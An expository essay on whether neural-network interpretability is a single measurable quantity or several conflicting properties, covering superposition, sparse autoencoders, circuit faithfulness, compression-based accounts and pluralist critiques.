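# Is interpretability one measurable quantity, and what happens when networks are trained on its proxies?

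## The four properties and the objects they are measured on

Interpretability researchers try to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Some measures of their progress track whether each part of a network has a single meaning. Others track how small an explanation of the network is, how closely the explanation matches the network's real computation, or how well someone who has read it can predict what the network will do.

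There are two disputes about these scores. The first is whether they measure one property or several that can conflict. The second is whether training a network to score well makes the network or its explanation clearer, or only moves the complexity somewhere the score does not count it. Understanding either dispute requires some technical background.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network computes in layers of neurons. For a given input, each neuron has a numerical value called its activation, and the activations of a layer together form a vector. The activations of a 512-neuron layer are a point in a 512-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. Most of the networks below are transformers, language models that read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Inside a transformer, attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP layers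 process each token separately. Both read from and write to a running vector called the residual stream.

Some neurons stand for one concept, but many don't. A neuron with several unrelated meanings is called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

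The usual way around the problem is to look for features instead of neurons. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and tentatively preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron. Their working assumption is that a network represents each feature $i$ as a direction $W_i$ in activation space. When several features are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the activation vector is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. A neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis.

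A network can represent more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This is possible because, although a space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes interference, where one active feature looks like a slight activation of the features it overlaps with. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then rarely occur together.

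Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to fit five features into two dimensions. With dense features, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons must be polysemantic, meaning they help represent several features. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this need not be a training failure and may be an efficient way for a network with too few dimensions to encode its features.

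The converse fails, because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a toy example of one on/off neuron and four equally common features A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three options the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, for a lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$.

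### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds its features in superposition, perhaps a second network can pull them apart. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the first one. In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write down, it has an encoder and a decoder:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

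The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $h$ of feature strengths (ReLU sets negative values to zero). The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, a column of $W_D$, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The whole set of learned features is the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. Training minimizes

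$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature strengths, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. With a larger $\lambda$, the autoencoder uses fewer features per input and reconstructs less accurately.

Three numbers usually describe the result.

- **L0** is the average number of features active on one input. The penalty in the loss is a stand-in for it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing dictionaries across the range from 20 to 200.
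- **Explained variance** is the fraction of the variance in the original activations that the reconstruction preserves, or $1 - \mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 / \mathbb{E}\|x-\bar{x}\|^2$, where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation.
- **Loss recovered** tests the reconstruction inside the model. Researchers splice $\hat{x}$ in where $x$ was, let the model run on, and see how much worse it predicts the next token. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction and $H_0$ its loss with the activations set to zero, the score is $(H^* - H_0)/(H_{\text{orig}} - H_0)$.

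A perfect reconstruction recovers 100% of the loss, and *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that an autoencoder that always outputs zero recovers 0%. The 4,096-feature dictionary recovered 79%, so splicing it in raised the model's loss by 21% of the increase caused by removing the layer. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advise caution with these figures because they expect a long tail of features, where each further gain takes more and more features.

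None of the three numbers measures whether the features are meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each activation vector its own feature, but those features would explain nothing. In practice, features are often much more informative. One feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and no single neuron in the layer picks out Arabic script in the same way.

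### Circuits, pruning and ablation

A dictionary is a list of parts. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one task. The example used from here on comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero (all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest models). One of their test tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

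An early MLP layer in the circuit produces two signals at the opening quote. The "quote detector" is positive for either kind of quote, and the "quote type classifier" is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening quote and copies the classifier's value to the end of the string, where it raises the probability of the matching mark. The circuit has 12 nodes (individual neurons and channels) and 9 edges (nonzero weights between them).

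Gao and colleagues used pruning to look for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed target loss. They attached an on/off mask to every node and trained the masks to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible.

Switching a node off is called ablation. Zero ablation sets the node's activation to zero. Mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues used, freezes it at its average over the training data. Resample ablation replaces it with the node's activation on another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that which circuit counts as optimal depends partly on the ablation method.

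Ablation also gives two checks on a finished circuit, and the quote circuit passes both. A circuit is sufficient if the network still does the task when researchers ablate everything outside it, and necessary if performance collapses when they ablate only the circuit.

### The four properties

**Monosemanticity** is the property of a unit that has a single meaning. A unit is whatever one interprets individually: a neuron, a dictionary feature or a circuit node. One node in the quote circuit comes close to being monosemantic. Across the whole training distribution, not just the quote task, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, though Gao and colleagues say they cherry-picked it. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (ICML 2026) counts five criteria in current use for "a single meaning", including firing on a coherent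 set of inputs and playing one causal role, and argues that a unit can meet one and fail another.

**Compactness** is the size of an explanation, counted in parts, connections or bits. The quote circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The count depends on the vocabulary. An explanation in terms of whole attention heads will have fewer parts than one in terms of single channels, but it will leave much more unexplained inside each part.

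**Faithfulness** is how far an explanation matches the computation that the network really performs, beyond matching its outputs. A lookup table from opening quotes to closing quotes would reproduce the network's answers on this task, and it would be an unfaithful account of how a network with a detector, a classifier and an attention head arrives at them. Most faithfulness scores nevertheless compare outputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a typical one,

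$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}$$

where $m$ is some measure of behaviour on the task, $M$ is the full model, $C$ the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. A perfect circuit gets 1. This is the loss-recovered formula again in a different setting, and it has the same limit. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), agreement between circuit and model on a single input says very little about whether they run the same algorithm. Averaging over many inputs helps, but it is still a comparison of outputs.

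**Simulatability** is how well a person or a model, given the explanation, can predict what the network will do. The quote circuit is a weak test, because any programmer would guess the right closing mark without it. Predicting the network's mistakes is a stronger test. Gao and colleagues also worked out a circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested, and found that it averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat, and this happens in both the full network and the pruned one.

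A similar test for dictionary features is automated. In SAEBench's version, a language model writes a description of a feature from examples, then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate it. The score is the accuracy of those predictions. They concern the behaviour of one feature, not the network's. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) treats the same kind of test as evidence of monosemanticity, which is one reason the properties are easy to confuse.

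### A unit, an explanation, a reader

The four properties belong to different kinds of objects. Monosemanticity is a property of a single unit, so one can assess whether a neuron has one meaning without knowing what the rest of the network does. Scoring a whole dictionary or network requires averaging over units, and the choice of average affects the result. Zhang and Wang found that in dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten that fire most often supply a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. A plain average over features gives those ten almost no weight.

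Compactness and faithfulness are properties of an explanation, not of the network it explains. A network used as its own explanation is perfectly faithful but not at all compact. One network can also have many explanations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "circuit non-uniqueness" for the case where two different circuits in the same model both preserve its performance on a task to within a set tolerance. If the circuits differ in size, the network has no single compactness unless one adds a rule for choosing between them, such as taking the smallest circuit that reaches a given loss.

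Simulatability also depends on the reader. Someone who knows what an attention head does can use a diagram of the nesting circuit to predict the failure on long lists, but someone who doesn't will get nothing from it, even though the network and the explanation are the same.

"Network A is more interpretable than network B" is always short for a more specific claim. For example, Gao and colleagues report that their weight-sparse models have circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same pretraining loss. They are comparing the smallest circuits that one pruning method found in each model, on 20 hand-written tasks, at equal task loss. This is a good comparison, but some of the gap could in principle come from the pruning method, which they say leaves in nodes that do little.

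### Why researchers want a single number

A single number for interpretability is useful because someone who changes a network's architecture or training needs to know whether the change made the network easier to understand, and reading circuits by hand is too slow. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits manually, which took about a researcher-day each. To compare whole families of models, they used the geometric mean of the number of circuit edges across their tasks. Plotting this measure against capability showed that sparser weights improve interpretability but reduce capability, while enlarging the model with the number of nonzero weights held fixed improves both. They note that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability". *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) similarly uses a cutoff for calling a neuron monosemantic, which it describes as arbitrary but sufficient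 to make trends visible.

Others have looked for a single measure of interpretability and given up, at least for now. Bricken and colleagues wanted a measure as convenient as test loss and tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data. This did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed. Dictionaries with hundreds of features active at once could score better than much sparser ones. They relied on several signals instead, including looking at the features themselves. Karvonen and colleagues likewise saw no single ideal metric and built a suite of eight.

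A measure that is good enough for comparing networks may still be a bad training target. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, *MechRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning agents to search for circuits, warns that a circuit can reach high faithfulness and still be an artefact of the reward. It therefore checks, among other things, whether the circuit contains the components that people had already identified by hand, and whether a random circuit of the same size would have done as well.

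## The case that interpretability is one property

Researchers have not agreed on a single score, but the four scores could all be imperfect measures of one underlying quantity. There are two main arguments that they are. One derives all four properties from compression. The other is statistical. If the scores have a common cause, they should rise and fall together.

### Explanation as compression

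The compression argument starts from a general claim about explanation, that understanding is tied to compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt this claim from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions, and they also let us predict where the pendulum will be next. Random noise has no shorter description, so there is nothing in it to understand.

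The minimum description length principle makes this quantitative. To send someone a dataset, one can first send a model of the data and then send whatever corrections the model needs. The best model is the one with the smallest total. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, treat the network as the data and the explanation as the model:

$$L(\text{network}) = \underbrace{L(\text{explanation})}_{\text{complexity}} + \underbrace{L(\text{network} \mid \text{explanation})}_{\text{cost of corrections}}$$

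The second term measures faithfulness, with fewer bits of correction meaning a more faithful explanation.

In its strongest form, the unifying view is that a network is interpretable to the extent that it has a short description of this kind, and that all four properties follow from this. Compactness is the first term and faithfulness is the second. Monosemanticity reduces the first term because describing a polysemantic neuron requires listing all its meanings and explaining how later layers tell them apart, which is unnecessary for a neuron with one meaning. Simulatability follows because a short description can reproduce a lot of behaviour only by exploiting regularities, which should also hold on inputs nobody has checked.

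The derivation works only if the explanation has to account for the network's internals. A code for outputs alone would favour the lookup table for quotation marks because the table is very short. Gauderis and colleagues rule out the table by requiring an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does, to within a set tolerance.

### Counting the bits in a dictionary

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, worked out the description length of a sparse autoencoder's output. Imagine sending a layer's activations to a friend. You send the decoder once, and then for each token you send which features are active and how strongly. The decoder is a one-off cost, so over a large dataset they ignore it. The cost per token is then at most about

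$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $D$ is the number of features in the dictionary, $\log_2 D$ is the number of bits needed to name one of them, and $B$ is the number of bits used for its strength.

For one public GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, this gives $65 \times (7 + 14.6) \approx 1{,}405$ bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison slightly favors the dictionary, because its reconstruction keeps only 93% of the variance.

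At the other extreme is a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible 128-token sequence, so that L0 is 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, but this looks like a mistake. That figure is 7 times $\log_2 D$, which is about 1,999, whereas their formula adds 7 to $\log_2 D$ and gives 2,006. The ordinary dictionary still has the shortest description length of the three, though by a much smaller margin. The better reason to reject the extreme dictionary is that the formula leaves out the size of the decoder, which would be astronomically large with an entry for every possible sequence.

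Description length therefore penalizes both extremes, while L0 keeps improving down to 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders of different widths but equal reconstruction error on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The one with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser autoencoders had features resembling whole digits, and denser ones had small fragments that were harder to interpret. Strokes are a sensible way to break up a digit, and the score involved no human judgement. But these are simple images, and Bricken and colleagues had no such success with their total-information measure on a language model.

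Description length also gives a rule for when a dictionary should split a feature. Suppose two properties, A and B, are each present on 10% of inputs. An autoencoder can learn one feature for each, or it can learn three mutually exclusive features for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-feature version always has a lower L0, because only one feature is active when both properties are present. But if A and B are independent, the three-feature version takes more bits per input to send (0.954 against 0.938, counting only which features are on). If they occur together on 8% of inputs, it takes only 0.685 bits, so the dictionary should include a separate feature for "both".

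Ayonrinde and colleagues don't think compression is enough, though. They also require independent additivity, which means that a reader can understand each feature without knowing which others are active. Without it, a reader of the GPT-2 dictionary would have to consider over 300 million pairs of features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. On their account, explanations are the compressions that help someone understand.

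This calculation also doesn't fully support the general argument, because the formula counts the bits needed to name a feature but not those needed to state what it means. A feature for Arabic script takes exactly as many bits to send as one that fires equally often on an arbitrary jumble of text. The argument that monosemanticity follows from compression requires a longer code that includes the definitions.

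### Shorter proofs and more understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested the link between length and understanding on whole networks. They used a different kind of description, a proof that the network is accurate. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average, and they all used the same method. The head gives a number about 3.4 times more attention than the number one below it, and it copies what it attends to.

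Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs proves its accuracy without any of this knowledge. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, nearly all of which use some knowledge of the model to avoid this work. Where a proof skips a calculation, it assumes the worst value the result could have taken, so the minimum accuracy it guarantees may be well below the true one. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it needs. They took fewer "unexplained dimensions" to mean more understanding. These are the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct.

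| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| Sub-cubic, quadratic attention | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

The cubic proof separates the head's contribution from the path that bypasses it and uses the fact that the order of the inputs hardly matters, so it only has to check sequences containing at most three different numbers. It needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. They need up to 16 times less computation than the cubic proof, but their guarantees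 are much weaker.

Across all the strategies, shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, which seems right. In the table, most of it comes from the gap between brute force and the other strategies. The sub-cubic proofs are all about the same length, and the low-rank one takes more operations than the basic one but leaves fewer dimensions unexplained.

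The trade-off between length and tightness is compatible with the unifying view, since a shorter explanation leaves more to correct. But the view requires better understanding to give a tighter guarantee at the same length, and there is some evidence that it does. One shortcut in the sub-cubic proof relies on knowing that parts of the model barely vary with one of the inputs. Removing that shortcut lowers the guarantee from 70% to 35% and leaves the proof about as long. Some proofs also assume that attention depends on size alone, which is nearly true of every model but fits some better than others. The guarantee was tighter for models that fit the assumption better, and in the clearest case this fit explained 41% of the variation between models.

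Noise is a harder problem for this view. Attention in these models comes from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues got good results when they approximated the product. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across a network. If so, a network could be easy to follow in outline and still have no short proof. Gauderis and colleagues' requirement on components has the same problem, because small errors in explaining each part may add up to a large error in explaining the whole.

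*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) endorses compact proofs as a test of accuracy and simplicity together, but counts these as two of several virtues an explanation can have. This position is weaker than the claim that interpretability is one property.

### The choice of language

One objection is that the length of a description depends on the language. The quote circuit takes a sentence or two to describe to someone who knows what an attention head is, but far longer in a language with only numbers and arithmetic.

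The standard reply from information theory is that an object's shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. That difference matters little for very large objects, but a translator from matrix arithmetic into human concepts might be much longer than the description of a 12-node circuit.

Another option is to fix a language and report it, as Gross and colleagues did with arithmetic operations. This makes comparisons objective, but the ranking might differ in the terms people think in. Gauderis and colleagues accept that an explanation's complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computational capabilities. They bound this complexity from above with a quantity that a computer can calculate from the model's structure, and derive a condition under which compressing the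 structure guarantees a more concise explanation for a person. Where the condition fails, the bound can't rank explanations, because one that takes at most 200 bits may still be shorter than one that takes at most 100.

The objection shows that the view depends on an empirical assumption about people and networks, but it doesn't defeat the view. The assumption is that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalize. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and present it as a conjecture.

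### Correlated scores and a common factor

The statistical argument needs no theory of explanation. Psychologists have long asked whether tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial reasoning all reflect one general ability, and the model they use applies here too. Take a set of dictionaries or networks, and standardize each score so that higher means more interpretable. The one-factor model is

$$s_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

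where $s_{ij}$ is the result of network $i$ on score $j$, $g_i$ is the network's level of the common quantity, $\lambda_j$ is the loading (how strongly score $j$ depends on that quantity), and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise that is independent from one score to the next.

The model implies that scores $j$ and $k$ have a correlation of $\lambda_j\lambda_k$, so if every loading is positive, every pair of scores should correlate positively. Among networks with the same $g$, the scores should be uncorrelated. With four scores, the model can also be tested without knowing $g$, because the products of correlations $r_{12}r_{34}$, $r_{13}r_{24}$ and $r_{14}r_{23}$ should be equal.

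The usual summary is the first factor's share of the variance, which is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by the number of scores. If four scores all correlate at 0.6, that eigenvalue is $1 + 3 \times 0.6 = 2.8$, and the share is 70%. If they all correlate at 0.3, the eigenvalue is 1.9 and the share is 47.5%. Four unrelated scores would give 25%.

However, a large first factor can be misleading. Suppose monosemanticity and simulatability correlate at 0.8, compactness and faithfulness also correlate at 0.8, and every other pair correlates at 0.2. The first factor then accounts for 55% of the variance, as it would if all the correlations were 0.4. But the four measures form two weakly linked clusters. The clusters show up in the second eigenvalue, which accounts for 35% of the variance instead of 15%. They also show up when we split the measures into two pairs and multiply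 the pairs' correlations, which gives 0.64 for one split and 0.04 for the other two.

The best positive evidence comes from *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which compares monosemanticity with a score called stability. A dictionary is stable if each activation vector breaks down into the dictionary's features in only one way. A theorem guarantees this when no input uses more than $K$ features and the overlap between any two feature directions is below $1/(2K-1)$. In real dictionaries, some inputs use too many features and some pairs of features overlap too much, so the score is the largest fraction $q$ for which the condition holds after excluding the worst $1-q$ of the inputs and of the pairs.

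To score monosemanticity, they sampled ten features from each dictionary and up to ten inputs that activate each feature, then found the largest group of those inputs that fits a single concept. A language model judged the inputs for text models, with some manual checking, and people judged them for image generators. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and dictionary type, the rank correlation between stability and monosemanticity was 0.71. Within each of the eight model-dataset pairs, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.93.

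This is good evidence that a score computed from sparsity and geometry can track whether features have one meaning. It isn't yet evidence for one common factor, because any positive correlation between two scores fits a one-factor model perfectly, and the check on products needs four scores. Other studies have found scores that don't correlate. Hu and colleagues also consider stability necessary but not sufficient for monosemanticity, since a clearly separated feature may still match no human category.

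The results for reconstruction are mixed. One type of dictionary had the best average reconstruction and the best average stability in all eight pairings, as one would expect if both reflected a single underlying quality. But in dictionaries that use a fixed number of features per input, cutting that number from 50 to 20 on one model raised stability from 39% to 85% and reduced explained variance from 89% to 80%. The cut also relaxes the permitted overlap from 1/99 to 1/39, so some of the gain in stability comes directly from the formula.

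### Who holds the view

Hardly anyone claims that interpretability is a single measurable quantity. Gauderis and colleagues come closest by defining the aim of interpretability as finding the least complex explanation that is faithful enough. But they let the user decide how faithful is enough, so complexity and faithfulness remain two numbers. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose description length as a working measure of interpretability, in addition to requiring independent additivity.

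More often, researchers work as if the view were true. Gao and colleagues did so when they compared weight-sparse transformers by circuit size. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues did so on a larger scale in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They split the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, optimizing the split so that only a few pieces matter on any input and the others can be ablated in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. One heading in their discussion reads "Interpretability demands Minimum Description Length, but of what kind of description?"

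Their objective rewards short and faithful descriptions and has no term for whether a person can name the pieces, yet they found the pieces highly interpretable, as the unifying view predicts. They also compared their method with transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate what a layer computes. Under standard training objectives, their pieces offered a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy but were only about as interpretable. If the scores all measured one thing, one would expect interpretability to improve too, unless the gain was too small for the test to detect.

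## The case that interpretability is several properties that can conflict

Before most of the scores existed, Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept". Papers of the time regularly called one model more interpretable than another without defining the word, and Lipton found no shared definition behind these claims, even an unstated one. Researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons, such as trusting a model, finding causes in data or checking decisions for fairness, and they attributed it to different properties of a model.

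### Lipton's analysis

Lipton separated transparency, which is about how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a trained model without necessarily revealing how it works. Captions, heat maps over images and lists of similar cases are post-hoc explanations.

He then divided transparency into three kinds, according to what a person understands. A model is simulatable if someone can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if we understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it converges to a unique solution. Decomposability is close to monosemanticity. Lipton's simulatability is stricter than being able to predict a network's outputs from an explanation, because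 the person has to do the model's calculations themselves, which requires the model to be small.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. People can explain their decisions afterwards, so they are interpretable in the post-hoc sense, but they have none of the three kinds of transparency. A linear model with 10,000 meaningful inputs is decomposable, but nobody could work through it by hand. Simulatability itself can refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction, and these can differ greatly. A decision tree of depth 20 can have about a million leaves, although each prediction takes only 20 steps.

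Lipton's main example was the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models do have more algorithmic transparency. But to match a deep network's accuracy, they often need heavily engineered inputs that are hard to interpret, whereas the deep network can use nearly raw data. The linear model is then less decomposable, and if it has enough inputs, it can also be less simulatable than a compact network. Lipton concluded that any claim about interpretability has to specify a definition.

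I think this shows that the notions *can* diverge, but not how often they do. Someone who thinks interpretability is one quantity could accept that the everyday word is ambiguous and still expect the four scores to rise and fall together in trained networks.

### Explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* also uses several criteria, but applies them to explanations instead of models. It draws on four traditions in the philosophy of science to list more than a dozen "virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. It presents three as the most important: simplicity, fruitfulness (predicting data that the explainer didn't have) and being hard to vary.

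An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit increases

$$\log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $x_T$ is the data that $E$ was made to fit and $k(E)$ is its complexity. With both terms in bits, this is the total description length from the compression argument with the sign reversed: $k(E)$ is the length of the explanation and $-\log P(x_T \mid E)$ is the cost of the corrections. So the pluralist framework contains the unifier's quantity. But it uses it only to compare an explanation with slight variations of itself, and it counts the other virtues separately.

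Simplicity also covers several properties. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation, conciseness is its length in bits, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently. In the earlier example of two independent properties, L0, which measures parsimony, favours a different dictionary from description length, which measures conciseness.

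The criteria for a good circuit can also conflict. A circuit should match the model's behaviour, still match it when researchers ablate the same parts of both (completeness), and have no unnecessary parts (minimality). *Evaluating Explanations* notes that a circuit can't always satisfy all three criteria. Suppose a network has a main component and a backup that takes over when the main one fails. A circuit containing only the main component is smaller than one containing both, and it matches the model's normal outputs. But it is incomplete, because if researchers ablate the main component in both the model and the circuit, the backup keeps the model working while the circuit fails.

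### Five criteria for a dictionary

Zhang and Wang take the purpose of a dictionary to be explaining a model's decisions in terms that people understand. They derive five criteria from this purpose, four of which follow from how features correspond to concepts.

Ideally, a mapping from features to the concepts they represent pairs each feature with exactly one concept. The mapping is one-to-one if no two features represent the same concept, and onto if every concept has a feature that represents it.

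| Criterion | What the lines must look like | Condition on the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No concept has two features | Features to concepts is one-to-one |
| Completeness | Every concept has a feature | Features to concepts is onto |
| Monosemanticity | No feature has two concepts | Concepts to features is one-to-one |
| No dead units | Every feature has a concept | Concepts to features is onto |

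The size of a dictionary limits which of these properties it can combine. Suppose there are $m$ features and $n$ concepts. A complete dictionary has at least $n$ lines and a monosemantic one has at most $m$, so a dictionary can't be both if $m < n$. With 80 monosemantic features and 100 concepts, at least 20 concepts have no feature. Similarly, a dictionary without dead units has at least $m$ lines and a non-redundant one has at most $n$, so a dictionary can't be both if $m > n$. With 120 features, 100 concepts and no duplicates, at least 20 features are dead.

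All four criteria can hold at once if $m = n$, but nobody knows $n$ for a real language model. Zhang and Wang say that researchers could in principle infer the set of concepts, but only if the dictionary is already close to the right size and its features are at a level of detail that people can check. The right size also depends on whether we count "colour" as one concept or each colour separately.

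The fifth criterion, per-input sparsity, has a different source, which is that no one could use an explanation with a thousand terms. A dictionary could match features to concepts perfectly and still activate that many features on one input. This criterion can conflict with the others even when the dictionary is the right size. If an input involves a thousand concepts, a dictionary limited to 50 active features has to leave most of them out or use features that combine several concepts.

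None of the five guarantees faithfulness. Zhang and Wang describe them as necessary but not sufficient for causal claims, which also depend on how later layers use the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish recovering a network's true features, describing features accurately, identifying the computation the network uses, and being useful for a task. These can agree, they write, but "their definitions do not imply agreement".

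One of their examples, from Makelov and colleagues (2024), shows how a successful experiment can support a false explanation. A direction in activation space can combine two components, one that correlates with a concept but has no effect on the output, and one that affects the output but is normally dormant. Copying activations along this direction from one input to another carries the concept's signal into the dormant component, and the model's answer changes as predicted. The edit has created a route that the model doesn't normally use, even though the result suggests that the model uses this direction to represent the concept.

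### Three explanations of one network

To compare the four properties, suppose a network takes one of 1,000 possible inputs and answers yes or no, and we have three candidate explanations of it. The first is a lookup table with 1,000 rows. The second is a two-line rule that gives the network's answer on 950 of the inputs. The third is a wiring diagram showing every neuron and weight.

| Explanation | Monosemanticity of its parts | Compactness | Faithfulness | Simulatability |
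|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1: each row is about one input | 0: 1,000 rows | 0: no internal steps | 1: right on every input |
| Two-line rule | 1: each line has one meaning | 1: two lines | 0: no internal steps | 0.95: wrong on 50 inputs |
| Wiring diagram | 0: many neurons are polysemantic | 0: every weight | 1: matches every step | 0: too long to work through |

The marks are crude, but no reasonable adjustment would make any candidate the best in every column. The rule comes closest, and its mark for faithfulness would be higher if someone found that the network uses the same rule internally.

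The faithfulness column uses what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's at each layer. If it used behavioural faithfulness, which compares only outputs, the lookup table and the wiring diagram would both get full marks.

The wiring diagram shows why faithfulness isn't enough. *Evaluating Explanations* considers a very similar case, the full record of a network's calculations on an input. The paper counts this record as a valid explanation because it is accurate, precise and falsifiable. But the paper doesn't count it as a good explanation, because the record doesn't compress anything, treats every input separately and makes no new predictions.

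### An index or a common cause

We could still add up the marks. With equal weights, the rule gets 0.74, the lookup table 0.50 and the wiring diagram 0.25. But the order depends on the weights. The wiring diagram ranks first whenever faithfulness has more than half the total weight. The lookup table ranks above the rule if simulatability has more than 20 times the weight of compactness. That weighting might suit someone who needs the right answer on every input and doesn't mind looking it up.

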